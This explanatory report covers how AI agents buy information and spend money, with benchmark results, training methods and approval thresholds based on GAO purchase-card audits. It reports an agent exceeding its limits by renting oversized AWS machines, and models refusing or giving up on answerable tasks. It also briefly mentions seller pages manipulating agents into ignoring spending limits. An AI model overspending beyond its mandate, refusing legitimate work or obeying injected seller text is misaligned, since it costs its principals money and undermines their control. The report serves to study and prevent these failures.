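A real seller would also need proof that the buyer had forgotten. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, suggest running the buyer's model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. The program would delete whatever the buyer declined. They cite tests in which such protection slowed language models by no more than 7%, but attackers have extracted secrets from this kind of hardware by observing its timing and memory use. Schlegel and Sun also describe adding escrow, so that the buyer pays before inspecting and gets its money back only after forgetting.

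Even if a model perfectly forgets whatever it declines to buy, letting it inspect information first changes which information sells. Suppose the model can inspect the supplier's credit report. If the rating is good, the company would sign anyway, so the model declines. If the rating is bad, the report saves the company about $9,355 on average, so the model buys. The agency then makes a sale only 31% of the time and would have to charge about $1,600 to earn an average of $500 per inspection. The company can also infer a good rating from the model's refusal to buy. Because the agency is paid only for bad ratings, it also has a reason to issue more of them.

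### When the inspecting model lacks context

A model that has read a passage may still misjudge it because it lacks other facts. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* raises this objection to the Information Bazaar, using an example with two related facts. To apply the example to the supplier, suppose the chance of a default is 10%. News of a lawsuit raises it to 40%, and news that the lawsuit is weak lowers it to 20%. The paper measures value by how far the buyer's forecast moves, so the first fact alone is worth twice as much as both together. A seller who knows both therefore earns more by not mentioning that the case is weak.

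The paper solves this by letting the inspecting model use the market too. Before deciding whether to buy the news of the lawsuit, the model posts a question about whether the news is worth buying. Other sellers can then offer the missing context, and another model inspects those offers. That model can post a question of its own, and so on down to a fixed depth. The models then make their buying decisions in reverse order, starting with the deepest purchase.

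Each model has to pass on what it bought, as the paper shows with a choice between rice and legumes. The buyer is offered the facts that raw legumes are toxic and that rice is unhealthy. The model inspecting these facts learns that boiling removes the toxins. If it discards this fact after deciding what to buy, the buyer will avoid legumes and eat rice. If it passes the fact on, the buyer can choose boiled legumes, the best option.

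The paper proves that, on average, this recursive method does at least as well as any other method that doesn't use information it hasn't bought. The proof assumes that the buyer's probabilities are right and that the buyer can calculate the value of every purchase, which current models often can't do. The authors have built a working server but report no experiments with models. The method also depends on someone having the missing fact and finding it worthwhile to sell. Each extra level of recursion uses more computing.

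### How current agents handle dishonest sellers

The *Agent Money Benchmark* tests whether agents notice when a seller is cheating them. Chen and colleagues ran 12 models, each with fixed settings, on 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers and 76 financial research questions with live data. The agents made real payments, ranging from a fraction of a cent to a few cents. Of the payment tasks, 27 mainly tested calculation, 27 tested working within a tight budget, and 26 involved dishonest sellers. Software checked each answer, payment and expense report.

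Even the weaker models could buy information successfully when the sellers were honest. In one valuation task, all 12 models made the same four purchases, spent $0.030 and passed. Overall, the models passed 94% of their runs on the budget tasks but only 66% on the tasks with dishonest sellers.

Charging twice for the same data and quoting above the list price accounted for 112 of the 141 times a seller fooled an agent. Agents paid the second charge in 52 of 108 encounters and accepted 60 of 343 inflated quotes. These rates aren't directly comparable, because an inflated quote counted as an encounter as soon as the agent saw it, while a repeat charge counted only after the agent had paid once.

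| Model | Payment tasks passed | Tasks with a payment or budget error | Research score out of 100 | Estimated waste per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.8% | 0% | 73.6 | $21.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 97.5% | 0% | 68.4 | $24.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.5% | 0% | 65.2 | $26.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.8% | 0% | 68.8 | $32.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.8% | 0% | 52.3 | $33.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 90.0% | 5.0% | 62.9 | $37.7 |
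| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.5% | 15.0% | 54.3 | $58.4 |
| Beam 1.0 | 76.3% | 12.5% | 41.8 | $58.7 |
| GLM 5.3 | 75.0% | 23.8% | 50.4 | $58.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.3% | 35.0% | 49.3 | $65.6 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 70.0% | 25.0% | 43.5 | $66.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 45.0% | 32.5% | 42.4 | $70.8 |

Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each passed 79 of the 80 payment tasks without a payment or budget error. Astra avoided every trap it met, and the other two each accepted one wrong delivery. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine of the repeat charges it met, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the same company, paid all nine. Sonnet passed every budget task but only 7 of the 26 tasks with dishonest sellers, so an agent that keeps to its budget may still be easy to cheat.

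### What the waste figures measure

Chen and colleagues' estimate of waste combines data fees and computing. If an agent fails a payment task, they count the whole cost of the run as waste. If a research answer scores 80 out of 100, they count 20% of its cost. They add up the wasted cost in each part of the benchmark, divide by the total cost of that part, and give the two shares equal weight:

Waste per $100 = 50 × wasted share of payment costs + 50 × wasted share of research costs

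For Claude Fable 5.2, the shares were 2.7% and 39.2%, which gives about $21. Data accounted for only about $0.15 of the $50 assigned to research, so more than $19 of the $21 was computing spent on research answers that lost points, and very little was money lost to sellers.

The measure can also greatly overstate the loss from a small payment error. Claude Sonnet 5.5 spent an average of $0.436 per payment task, almost all of it on computing. If a run at that cost included one duplicate charge of $0.001, the measure would count the full $0.436 as waste, more than 400 times the money lost.

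Weighting by cost also makes expensive questions count for more. If a model spends $1 on a perfect answer and $9 on one that earns nothing, it misses half the points but wastes 90% of the money. GPT-6 Astra missed 31% of the research points when every question counted equally and 65.5% when questions were weighted by cost. All 12 models did worse under cost weighting, perhaps because difficult questions need more computing and are also easier to get wrong.

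The ranking also depends on the mix of tasks. Fable has the lowest waste with an even split, but GPT-6.1 Sol overtakes it when payment tasks make up more than about 83% of spending. If Chen and colleagues instead pool what each model actually spent, Opus comes first with 20.2% waste against Fable's 24.4%. Fable wasted a smaller share of its money on both kinds of task, but Opus spent more of its money on payment tasks, where both models wasted little. The estimates are also uncertain, and Fable's 95% interval of $12.5 to $29.4 overlaps with those of Sol and Opus.

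None of these figures measures overspending, because a sensible purchase that turned up nothing can still count as waste. An answer with 80% of the points may also be worth its full value or nothing, depending on which parts the client needed.

The payment results are easier to interpret, but each model ran each task only once, so they don't show how much a model's behaviour varies between runs. The sums were tiny, and an agent might take more care with a $500 report. DeepSeek V4 Pro graded the research answers first, including its own, although the researchers then reviewed every score. BlockRun, the company behind the benchmark, has a stake in the results because it also operates the gateway through which it ran all 12 models.

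### Checks before and after paying

Duplicate payments and inflated prices were the main cause of 110 of the 175 failed payment runs. Ordinary software can catch both by comparing a quote with the seller's price list and the agent's past receipts, so a principal doesn't have to rely on the model to notice them. Before paying, the agent or its software should:

1. Confirm that the item could change the answer and that the mandate allows the purchase.
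2. Check the seller's payment address as well as its name, because an impostor can copy the name.
3. Compare the quote with the list price. If the quote is higher, find out why or try another seller.
4. Search past receipts for the same item, matching the company, period and version. If the agent has the item, it should use that copy. If it paid but received nothing, it should ask for delivery before considering a second payment.
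5. Check that the quote hasn't expired. If it has, get a new one and compare the price again.

An honest seller can still supply data that doesn't answer the question. In one research task, a user said that the odds of a cut in US interest rates had jumped on Polymarket, a prediction market, and asked why. GPT-6 Astra spent $0.012 and found that the movement was actually in the odds of a rate rise. It scored 72. DeepSeek V4 Pro spent $0.0225 on market data but never confirmed that it was looking at the right central bank meeting, and it scored zero. After delivery, the agent should:

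1. Confirm that it received the right item, including the company, date, market and units. The share counts in the family office's task were in thousands, so an agent that overlooked this would get a market value a thousand times too small.
2. Check that the data is complete and usable. If it isn't, record a failed delivery and ask for a replacement or refund.
3. Link each figure in the answer to the delivery it came from and the receipt for it, so that someone else can trace it.

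If the seller won't fix a failed delivery, the agent should treat a replacement as a new purchase and ignore the money already spent when deciding whether to buy it.

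## How agents spend too much or too little

Even when every seller is honest, an agent can buy far more than a task needs, or stop before buying the one source that would have settled the question. In May 2026, an agent overspent badly while trying to map DN42, a network on which hobbyists practise running internet infrastructure. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) quotes the agent's request to join, in which it wrote that its user wanted an index of the network and had set a deadline of the following week, when the agent's access to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, would expire. One participant asked whether the network's routing records were already free to download. Another believed they weren't available on the open internet. A list of live machines would have required a scan in either case.

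One agent had full access to its operator's AWS account. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, it rented five large machines, each with 48 virtual processors and a 22.5-gigabit-per-second connection, so it could scan at 20 gigabits per second with spare capacity. It then ran its setup template repeatedly, which duplicated the whole system. The operator noticed about a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. Others judged that a $5-a-month server could have handled the job.

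The extra capacity had almost no value. Any one of the five machines already exceeded the agent's target speed, and the target made little sense. DN42 takes its newer addresses from a block of about 10³⁶. At 20 gigabits per second, contacting every address would take about a billion trillion years. Any practical scan has to pick out a small number of likely addresses, and a small server can do that. Lan Tian also describes attempts to mislead the agent and waste its outgoing traffic, which may have added to the bill.

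### Causes of overspending

The DN42 agent's request mentioned an index and a deadline, but not speed or reliability. Agents may choose oversized systems because much of the published advice on cloud systems is for businesses that can't tolerate downtime. The usual sign is a plan with much more capacity than the task can use and no cheaper alternative. An agent can avoid this by starting with the smallest option that might work, measuring its progress, and paying for more only if it would otherwise miss the deadline.

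Agents also overspend when they can't see their spending. InfoQ reports that AWS billing data can lag by up to 24 hours, so the DN42 agent could have checked its bill several times without seeing most of the cost. But AWS records the launch of a machine within minutes. An agent, or software monitoring it, can multiply the number of running machines by their hourly price and subtract the result from the budget straight away.

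People can miss these costs too. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon’s $1.8m Claude blunder shows AI’s runaway costs*, reports that Amazon spent $1.8 million using Claude to match author records with products in its store. The job failed, and it ran 860% over budget without anyone noticing for five months. A financial auditing tool also overshot its budget, by about $541,000. The matching job spent its money on computing, so a system that checked only payments to data sellers would have missed the overspending.

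An agent can't judge whether a cost is justified unless it knows what the result is worth. If it is told only to "create an index of the network", it can't tell whether the index is worth $20 or $20,000, and a faster scan will always look slightly better than a slower one. Such an agent tends to spend more when its budget grows, even if the task stays the same. The principal can prevent this by stating what the result is worth. If the DN42 agent had been told the index was worth $20, it could have ruled out the large machines before renting any.

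An agent may also underestimate how likely it is to be right already and keep buying confirmation, as in the earlier example of a credit report on a supplier that was almost certainly good. To detect this, the agent can write down its answer before each purchase and count how often the purchase changes it. Suppose it makes 200 purchases at $0.50 each and four of them correct a wrong answer. Each correction has cost $25, which is too much if a wrong answer costs the principal $5 but worth paying if it costs $500. If the purchases aren't worth it, recalibrating the agent's confidence should reduce them.

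### Retrying a task that will fail

Endless retries, by contrast, happen because the agent expects the next attempt to work. Its log contains the same call repeated with small changes, or the same setup template run several times. The DN42 operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed", but a more capable model isn't necessarily better at recognising when to stop.

Lin and colleagues tested this in *BAGEN* with five models on four kinds of task: a box-pushing puzzle, search questions, software repairs and warehouse management. They recorded each attempt, then replayed it and asked the same model at every turn to estimate a range for the resources it still needed or to declare that it couldn't finish. They measured resources in dollars, weeks and storage space for the warehouse task, and mainly in tokens for the others.

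In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. In attempts that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Most of their warnings of failure came in the final fifth of the attempt, when stopping would have saved little.

The correlation of about 0.35 mentioned earlier means that differences in task success account for only about 12% of the differences in skill at predicting costs. On software repairs, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 fixed 72% of the problems and GPT-5.2 Instant fixed 58%, but the true remaining cost fell within GPT-5.2's predicted range 44% of the time and within Opus's only 30%. The correlation is uncertain because Lin and colleagues give the same figure for more than one measure of prediction. It is also based on at most 20 combinations,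 so the true value could be anywhere from about zero to 0.7.

Even late warnings are useful. When Lin and colleagues ended each attempt as soon as the model declared success impossible, they saved 28–64% of the tokens used in failed attempts. The success rate fell by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the attempts they stopped would have succeeded.

Whether this is a good trade depends on what the task is worth. Suppose 40% of attempts fail at a cost of $1 each, and stopping early saves half the cost of each failure but lowers the success rate by three percentage points. The rule then saves 20 cents per task on average, so it is worth using only if a completed task is worth less than about $6.70. The rule saved almost nothing on the search questions, the task most like buying information, because those attempts usually ended within a few turns.

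### Testing both failures together

A test that only rewards low spending can't distinguish a careful agent from one that never buys anything. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes some tasks that need an expensive source and others that don't. Its 304 tasks are built from existing question sets, and each action has a price in abstract units: 18 for a local search, 22 for opening a document, 70 for a wider web search, 260 for a deep research tool, and 520 for asking a person.

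| Type of task | Number | Right decision |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is beyond the reach of a cheap search | 115 | Buy deep research |
| All the evidence is supplied, and two AI models are on offer | 107 | Use the expensive model for 54 and the cheap one for 53 |
| An ordinary search already shows the answer | 72 | Search, read and stop |
| The question rests on a false premise | 10 | Look at the evidence, then decline to answer |

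To pass, an agent had to respond correctly, consult evidence where the task required it and stay within the budget. Wu and colleagues tested three models that chose among the priced tools. For comparison, they ran scripts that followed fixed rules. The scripts could read the correct answers, so their scores reflect only their choice of actions.

| | First two types (222 tasks) | Last two types (82 tasks) | All tasks | Worse of the two groups | Average cost |
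|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script that always escalates | 100% | 12% | 76.3% | 12.2% | 335 |
| Claude Sonnet | 30% | 7% | 24.0% | 7.3% | 207 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 6% | 17.4% | 6.1% | 268 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 5% | 3.9% | 3.6% | 97 |

The script that always pays for the expensive option passes 76.3% of all tasks because the first group is so much larger. Wu and colleagues therefore also score each agent by the worse of its two group results, which is 12.2% for this script. An agent can do well on this score only if it buys expensive help when it needs it and not otherwise.

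The score still does not capture some waste. The first group includes the 53 tasks for which the cheap model is good enough, but their budgets also cover the expensive model, so an agent that always pays for the expensive one can pass all 53.

Sonnet broke the budget on 74% of the 72 tasks that an ordinary search could answer, and Gemini on 99%. The overruns were less serious than these rates imply. In one such task, the budget was 90 units and the scripted cheap route used 82, so opening one more document would have broken the budget. When Wu and colleagues varied the budget for these tasks and set it at 90 units, Sonnet spent an average of 122 and Gemini 116.

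| Budget | GPT-5.4's average spending | Sonnet's | Gemini's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 34 | 122 | 116 |
| 240 | 62 | 161 | 191 |
| 480 | 90 | 191 | 248 |

Gemini bought deep research on 19.4% of the tasks at the largest budget, up from 1.4% at the smaller budgets. The extra spending was mostly unnecessary, because the questions were the same at every budget and an ordinary search could answer them all.

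GPT-5.4, by contrast, spent too little. In the main test, it never bought deep research on any of the 115 tasks that required it. The full route to an answer cost about 322 units, so Wu and colleagues tried budgets of 202, 370 and 644. GPT-5.4 bought deep research 0, 1 and 3 times respectively, a rate of no more than 3%. It used no tools at all in 64–79% of attempts at these budgets, so a lack of money doesn't explain why it bought so little.

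The models did each task only once in the main test, and an AI grader marked most of the answers. A human reviewer agreed with the grader on 92% of a sample of 96 answers. In every disagreement, the grader accepted an answer the reviewer rejected, so the true scores are probably a little lower.

Wu and colleagues also tested coding agents. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 passed 54% of the first group and 96% of the second. But those tests measured running time and file changes rather than priced purchases, so they provide little evidence of how well the agents spend money.

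All three models in the priced test now have successors. The newer models that Chen and colleagues tested did well on tasks with tight budgets, so current agents may be much better at keeping to a limit. Those results don't show whether agents buy an expensive source when they need one.

### Causes of underspending

GPT-5.4 had the lowest average cost of the three models but the highest cost per success, so a principal who compared only average costs would have chosen the worst value. Dividing average cost by the share of tasks passed gives about 2,490 units per success for GPT-5.4, 1,540 for Gemini and 860 for Sonnet.

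Part of the problem was that GPT-5.4 often guessed from memory on questions that an ordinary search could answer, and only 25% of its answers to those questions were right. A model can produce a plausible answer to almost any question, so it may not detect that it lacks information. A specific claim with no document or purchase to support it is a sign of guessing. The principal can require a source for any fact that the decision depends on, especially one that changes over time, such as a price.

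Overconfidence is a more general cause, because it can also affect an agent that has looked at some evidence. As the supplier example showed, an agent that is too sure of its answer can value a useful report at zero. In its record, the principal will see high stated confidence, few purchases, and mistakes that a cheap source would have prevented. But an agent that buys nothing may never discover those mistakes. The principal can occasionally have it buy a source it says it doesn't need, and use the results to correct its stated confidence.

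Some agents decline to answer for lack of evidence instead of buying more. GPT-5.4 did this on 45 of the 115 questions that required deep research. Gemini did it on 59% of all the answerable questions, although it spent more than the other two models. An agent can therefore overspend and underspend on the same task, by paying for several weak sources and then stopping before it buys the one that would have helped.

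Stopping is sometimes right, as in the ten tasks with a false premise. To check whether it is, an agent about to give up should name the best source it hasn't bought, that source's full cost, and the chance that it would settle the question. The agent can then apply the stopping checklist to that source.

### Training agents to weigh cost

Developers can reduce both failures by including cost in the reward, the score that a model learns to maximise during training. Suppose a correct answer is worth $10 and a search costs $1. A search that raises the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 70% adds $2 of value, so it is worth buying. One that raises it from 90% to 95% adds 50 cents, so it isn't worth buying. A model rewarded only for correct answers learns to buy both searches, while one rewarded for the answer's value minus the cost of its searches learns to buy only the first.

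In *One Policy, Any Budget*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the budget during training and rewarded the model for saving searches. They note that earlier methods that rewarded models for fewer searches gave the user no way to set a budget. A model trained with only one budget can also learn a fixed habit, such as searching three times whatever the limit.

Their method, AnySearch, has two stages:

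1. The budget starts at five searches and gradually falls to one. At every turn, the model sees how many searches it has left, and its instructions tell it to consider whether it has enough information and whether another search is worthwhile.
2. The model sees only the total budget at the start and has to keep track for itself. The budget varies between one and five, and the training uses a budget more often if the model's accuracy at that budget is behind its best.

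The model attempts each question several times and earns an efficiency reward only when its answer is correct:

Efficiency reward = (unused searches / budget) × (1 − (searches used − fewest) / (most − fewest))

"Fewest" and "most" refer to the searches used in the correct attempts at the same question. Suppose the budget is five searches, one attempt succeeds after two, and the other correct attempts used between one and four. The first factor is 3/5, the second is 2/3, and the efficiency reward is 0.4. An attempt that gives a wrong answer after one search gets no efficiency reward for the four searches it didn't use.

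The training then multiplies the efficiency reward by a weight that depends on the share of correct attempts. If the model gets a question right in two of eight attempts, saving searches counts for a quarter as much as it would if every attempt were right. This encourages the model to find the answer to a hard question before it tries to find it with fewer searches.

Sun and colleagues trained three small models and tested them on seven sets of questions. With Qwen2.5-7B and a budget of five searches, AnySearch answered 43.1% of questions correctly on average, compared with 40.3% for the best rival. On one set, Bamboogle, its accuracy rose from about 40% with five searches to about 42% with eight, a larger budget than any it had in training. But Bamboogle has only 125 questions, so the rise is two or three more correct answers.

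The results without the efficiency reward are stronger evidence. In tests of Qwen3-4B on another set of questions, removing that reward lowered accuracy from 37.5% to 34.8% and reduced correct answers per search by about a third. Keeping the reward at full weight on hard questions also lowered accuracy, to 35.4%.

Sun and colleagues checked whether AnySearch had learned to stop searching too early. On 41 questions, or 0.33% of the set, it gave a wrong answer with searches left over, while the version without the efficiency reward got the question right. Overall, AnySearch got 417 questions right that the other version got wrong, and the reverse was true of 77.

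AnySearch trains a model to ration searches, but it treats every search as equally expensive and every correct answer as equally valuable. With a budget of five, an extra search lowers the first factor of the efficiency reward by 0.2, whether the search costs a cent or $50 and whether the decision involves $10 or $10,000. To teach an agent to spend money well, the training would also have to vary the prices and the stakes.

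Training can go wrong if it penalizes spending only when the agent exceeds its budget. Suppose an agent has $6 left and can buy a $5 credit check that would save the principal $60 on average. There is a 10% chance that extra charges will bring the cost to $7, $1 over budget. After its cost, the check gains the principal $54.80 on average. If the training penalty for going over budget is equivalent to $1,000, the expected penalty is $100, so the agent learns not to buy the check. If the reward also gives no credit for the $60 saved, even a small penalty is enough to deter the agent from buying.

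A more severe penalty makes the agent even more cautious. Wu and colleagues define a rational agent with a formula that assigns a value of minus infinity to going over budget. An agent that followed this formula literally would refuse any purchase that might put it over budget, however valuable the information.

The same penalty doesn't prevent waste when costs are certain. An agent with $6 left could pay exactly $5 for a report worth $1 without losing any reward. Penalizing an agent only for breaking the cap therefore makes it too cautious near the cap and too careless well below it.

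This argument follows from the incentives, and Sun and colleagues didn't test it. They didn't need such a penalty in training because the model couldn't search again once its budget ran out. Liu and colleagues saw excessive caution in GPT-5 nano, which fits the argument, but they hadn't trained the model with such a penalty.

Lin and colleagues saw a similar problem when they trained a small model to predict its remaining costs. When trained only with reinforcement learning, which teaches through rewards, the model sometimes learned to declare every task impossible. Showing it correct examples first prevented this. On the box-pushing puzzle, its accuracy at predicting whether it could finish rose from 25.5% to about 90%. But the skill was largely specific to the task. Trained models moved to a different kind of task earned only 17–36% of the reward they had earned on the original one.

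A developer can avoid the problem with the cap by using ordinary software to block any payment that would exceed it. The training reward can then subtract every dollar spent and give full credit for the value of a better decision, so the agent loses reward both when it skips a valuable purchase and when it makes a poor one.

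## Setting budgets, spending limits and approval thresholds

Software can enforce a cap only after the principal has chosen one, and a cap alone doesn't tell the agent what is worth buying. Both belong in the mandate. A useful mandate states:

- the decision that the information is for, and its deadline
- what a better decision is worth
- which sellers and kinds of data the agent may use
- the spending limits per purchase, per task and per period, and whether they include computing
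- whether the agent may pay for trials that help only with later tasks
- when the agent must ask a person, and what it should do if nobody answers

For the company deciding whether to sign with a new supplier, the mandate might read:

> Advise us whether to sign the supplier contract. We decide at 5 p.m. on Friday. Signing would gain us $10,000 if the supplier is good and cost us $15,000 if it is bad. You may buy company filings, court records and credit reports. Don't buy personal data about the supplier's staff, and don't tell sellers why we are asking. Spend at most $600 on any one purchase and $1,000 on this task, including computing. All supplier checks together may cost at most $3,000 this month. You may use up to $50 of the task budget to try sellers that could help with later checks. Don't take out subscriptions. Ask the purchasing manager before any purchase of $100 or more, and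 whenever your unreviewed purchases reach $250 in total. If you have no reply by noon on Friday, don't buy. Give your best advice and say what is missing. Your authority to buy ends when we decide.

Payment software can't enforce sentences like these directly. In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) recommends that the agent's provider keep the original request and translate it into rules that other systems can check. The user would approve the rules before the agent starts. Software can easily check the $600 limit, but deciding whether a purchase is relevant to the supplier decision takes judgement.

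### Deriving an approval threshold

A spending limit stops the agent from spending more, while an approval threshold makes it wait for a person to approve the purchase. The right threshold is the price above which reviewing a purchase saves more than it costs.

Suppose a review takes four minutes of a manager's time at $60 an hour, which comes to $4. If 5% of the agent's proposed purchases would waste their whole price, and the manager catches 80% of those, reviewing a purchase saves 0.05 × 0.8 = 4% of its price on average. This is more than $4 if the price is above $100. In general:

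Approval threshold = review cost / (chance of a bad purchase × share of bad purchases caught)

If only 1% of purchases are bad, the threshold rises to $500. The principal can therefore set different thresholds for different kinds of purchase, such as $100 for new sellers and $500 for sellers with a good record.

Several other costs belong in the formula:

- **Delay.** If waiting for an answer costs the principal $6 on average, each review costs $10 and the threshold rises to $250.
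- **Good purchases refused.** If the manager wrongly refuses 2% of good purchases, and each would have gained the principal $50, this adds about 95 cents to the cost of a review. Without any delay, the threshold would be about $124.
- **Losses smaller than the price.** A $100 report that is worth $60 to the principal wastes only $40. If bad purchases typically waste 40% of their price, the threshold rises from $100 to $250.
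- **Losses larger than the price.** A query can reveal a confidential plan to the seller. If a bad purchase costs the principal $60 on top of its price, the threshold falls from $100 to $40. If the extra loss is $100 or more, every such purchase needs a review, however cheap it is.

For a subscription, the agent should compare the whole commitment with the threshold. A $30 monthly subscription that nobody cancels for a year costs $360.

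The inputs don't have to be exact. Reviewing a $90 purchase under the first set of assumptions costs $4 and saves $3.60, so a threshold that is slightly too low wastes only 40 cents. A threshold of $10 would be much worse, because reviewing a thousand $10 purchases would cost $4,000 and save $400. The principal can start with a cautious guess about how often purchases are bad and revise it after auditing a sample. The principal can also occasionally add a bad purchase to the queue to learn how many the manager catches.

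### Reviewers who approve by habit

The formula assumes that reviewers look at what they approve. GAO's *Purchase Cards* (2002), an audit by the US Congress's spending watchdog, found that Army reviewers often didn't. About 109,000 soldiers and civilians had cards for small purchases and spent $2.4 billion with them in fiscal year 2001. An approving official was supposed to check each cardholder's statement every month. GAO sampled transactions at five installations and looked for records of four controls.

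| Installation | No advance approval | Nobody but the buyer confirmed receipt | No review by the approving official | No invoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenhower Army Medical Center | 60% | 71% | 86% | 26% |
| Fort Benning | 46% | 75% | 73% | 16% |
| Fort Hood | 36% | 65% | 66% | 7% |
| Natick | 25% | 55% | 40% | 14% |
| Texas Army National Guard | 69% | 87% | 41% | 14% |

A missing record doesn't prove that nobody checked, and GAO's samples don't represent the whole Army. But some individual cases leave little doubt that charges went unchecked. One cardholder at Fort Benning charged $30,000 in personal goods and cash advances over 178 transactions, and the charges continued after the cardholder retired. GAO concluded that the approving official's certification was apparently a "rubber stamp".

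Many approving officials had too much to review. Reviewing was usually one of their "other duties as assigned" and came behind work on which the Army evaluated them. One official had 18 cardholders, including one who spent about $100,000 a month, and told GAO there was no time to review every bill. The Army's guidance suggested at most seven cardholders per official, but 21 officials had more than a hundred.

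An AI agent can overload a reviewer much faster than a cardholder can. Suppose a manager has an hour a day for reviews, enough for 15 requests at four minutes each, and the agent sends 60. If the manager examines 15 and approves the rest unread, the share of bad purchases caught falls from 80% to 20%. The average review cost also falls, from $4 to $1, so the formula still gives a threshold of $100 despite the lost protection. With the $6 cost of delay included, the threshold rises from $250 to $700, because every request still waits.

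The principal should raise the approval threshold until the manager can examine every request that reaches it. The agent can make each review quicker by stating the price, the decision the purchase could change, the purchase's expected value, and what the agent would do without it.

### Separating the buyer from the approver

Purchasing rules usually require that someone other than the buyer approve a purchase. GAO found that a soldier had charged $630 to an escort service during a short period as both the cardholder and the official responsible for the bill. But a buyer and an approver can also collude. At Eisenhower, investigators found that a cardholder, the approving official and several others had worked together to buy an estimated $100,000 of electronics and other goods for themselves.

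A person or a second AI model can approve an AI agent's purchases. A model's review might cost 2 cents and catch half of the bad purchases. If 5% of purchases are bad, the threshold for that review is 80 cents, so a model can check purchases far too small to justify a manager's review. But a reviewer built on the same model as the buyer may make the same mistakes and so catch very little. The reviewer should also see the seller's quote and past receipts directly, since an agent that has misread a quote will describe it wrongly in its request.

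### Lessons from micro-purchases

US government officials can usually buy with a card and skip most of the procedures for larger contracts, such as seeking competing bids, when a purchase is below the micro-purchase threshold. The threshold was $2,500 at the time of GAO's audit. The Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025) records an increase from $10,000 to $15,000 on October 1, 2025, with lower thresholds of $2,000 for some construction work and $2,500 for some services.

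The threshold was still $15,000 in July 2026. A legislative proposal published by the General Services Administration would raise it first to $25,000, then to $50,000 in October 2027 and $100,000 after September 2030. Congress did not enact a similar proposal in 2025.

The 2025 increase adjusted for inflation, which fits the formula for approval thresholds. Reviews become more expensive as wages rise, so a threshold fixed in dollars gradually becomes too low. But the government's figure is far too high for most AI agents. If 5% of purchases are bad and a review catches 80% of them, a $15,000 threshold makes sense only if each review costs $600. A competition between bidders might cost that much, but a manager can glance at an agent's request for less.

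A general threshold is also a poor guide to how much any one buyer should be able to spend. GAO found that Army installations usually set each card's single-purchase limit at the $2,500 maximum, even for rarely used cards. The installations set monthly limits at round figures such as $10,000 or $100,000, with little sign that anyone had considered what the cardholder needed. GSA's *Smart Bulletin No. 002* (2025) reminds agencies that they don't have to set card limits at the new maximum and should consider what they need to buy.

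### Small purchases that add up

An agent that makes fifty purchases at $99 each spends $4,950 without reaching a $100 threshold. Federal rules prohibit buyers from splitting a purchase to stay below a limit, but GAO found many apparent cases. At Fort Stewart, two cardholders working for the same official spent $16,000 on executive furniture over several days. A training unit at Fort Benning spent $111,721 on doors from one seller in 84 transactions averaging $1,330. Its officials had refused to set up a single agreement with the seller that might have lowered the price.

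An agent can produce the same pattern without trying to avoid review, because it buys information in small pieces as it works. The control should therefore apply to total spending, whatever the agent's motive, and count spending by all agents working for the same principal. Otherwise an agent could divide a purchase among several helper agents, as the official at Fort Stewart divided the furniture between two cardholders.

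Cumulative review also makes cheap items worth checking. A manager might need $10 worth of time to look through a batch of similar purchases. If 5% of purchases are bad and the manager catches 80% of those, the review pays for itself once the batch totals $250, however many purchases it contains. The $250 figure in the sample mandate comes from this calculation.

The batch should ideally list planned purchases, because a review after payment often can't recover the money, though it can still stop an agent from repeating a mistake. At Eisenhower, a cardholder spent $30,000 on personal items in about two months while the usual approving official was away. A manager who monitored the unit's total budget eventually noticed.

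If the repeated purchases are legitimate, the principal can approve the whole series in advance. Some units at Fort Hood had blanket approval for routine office supplies under $300. An agent could have permission to spend up to $200 a month on company filings from a named seller. The monthly limit matters because a per-item limit alone would again allow the fifty $99 purchases.

### When limits cause underspending

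A spending limit blocks valuable purchases as well as wasteful ones. The credit report in the supplier example costs $500 and leaves the company $2,400 better off on average. If the agent has a firm limit of $100 per purchase, the company loses that gain. If $100 is instead an approval threshold, the agent can ask to buy the report. If the review and delay cost $10, the company gains $2,390 on average.

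This works only if the agent asks. An agent that has learned to avoid interrupting people may skip the purchase or choose something cheaper that doesn't need approval. If a $95 summary of the supplier's finances is worth $600, buying it gains the company $505, but that is $1,885 less than it would gain if the agent asked for the full report. The mandate should state plainly that when a purchase reaches the threshold, the agent should ask for approval rather than give up on it.

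An agent shouldn't request approval for every purchase above the threshold. If a request costs $10 and the manager approves nine out of ten good ones, the agent should ask only when the purchase would gain the principal more than about $11. For smaller gains, it should carry on without the information. It should also list the purchases it skipped because of a limit, so the principal can see what the limit costs.

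The principal can use similar arithmetic to set the limit on a whole task. Suppose most tasks need less than $20 of information, but 3% need $60 and would then gain the principal $200 after costs. Raising the limit from $20 to $60 gains $6 per task on average. If the agent malfunctions in 1% of tasks and spends everything it can, the higher limit costs an extra 40 cents per task on average, so the increase is worth making. Raising the limit again to $10,000 would cost another $99.40 per task on average and gain almost nothing.

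The principal can also combine the two controls by letting the agent spend $20 freely and up to $60 with approval. A malfunctioning agent could then waste at most $20 without approval.

### Enforcing limits outside the model

An instruction in a model's prompt isn't a spending limit, because the model can overlook it or a seller's web page can persuade the model to ignore it. Ordinary software should hold the keys to the wallet, so that the model can only request a payment. Before paying, the software should:

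1. Check the seller and the type of data against the mandate.
2. Add the price to the running totals for the task and the period, including purchases by other agents.
3. Refuse the payment if any total would exceed its limit.
4. Hold the payment for approval if the price or the unreviewed total has reached its threshold.
5. Reserve the money, make the payment, and release the reservation if the payment fails.

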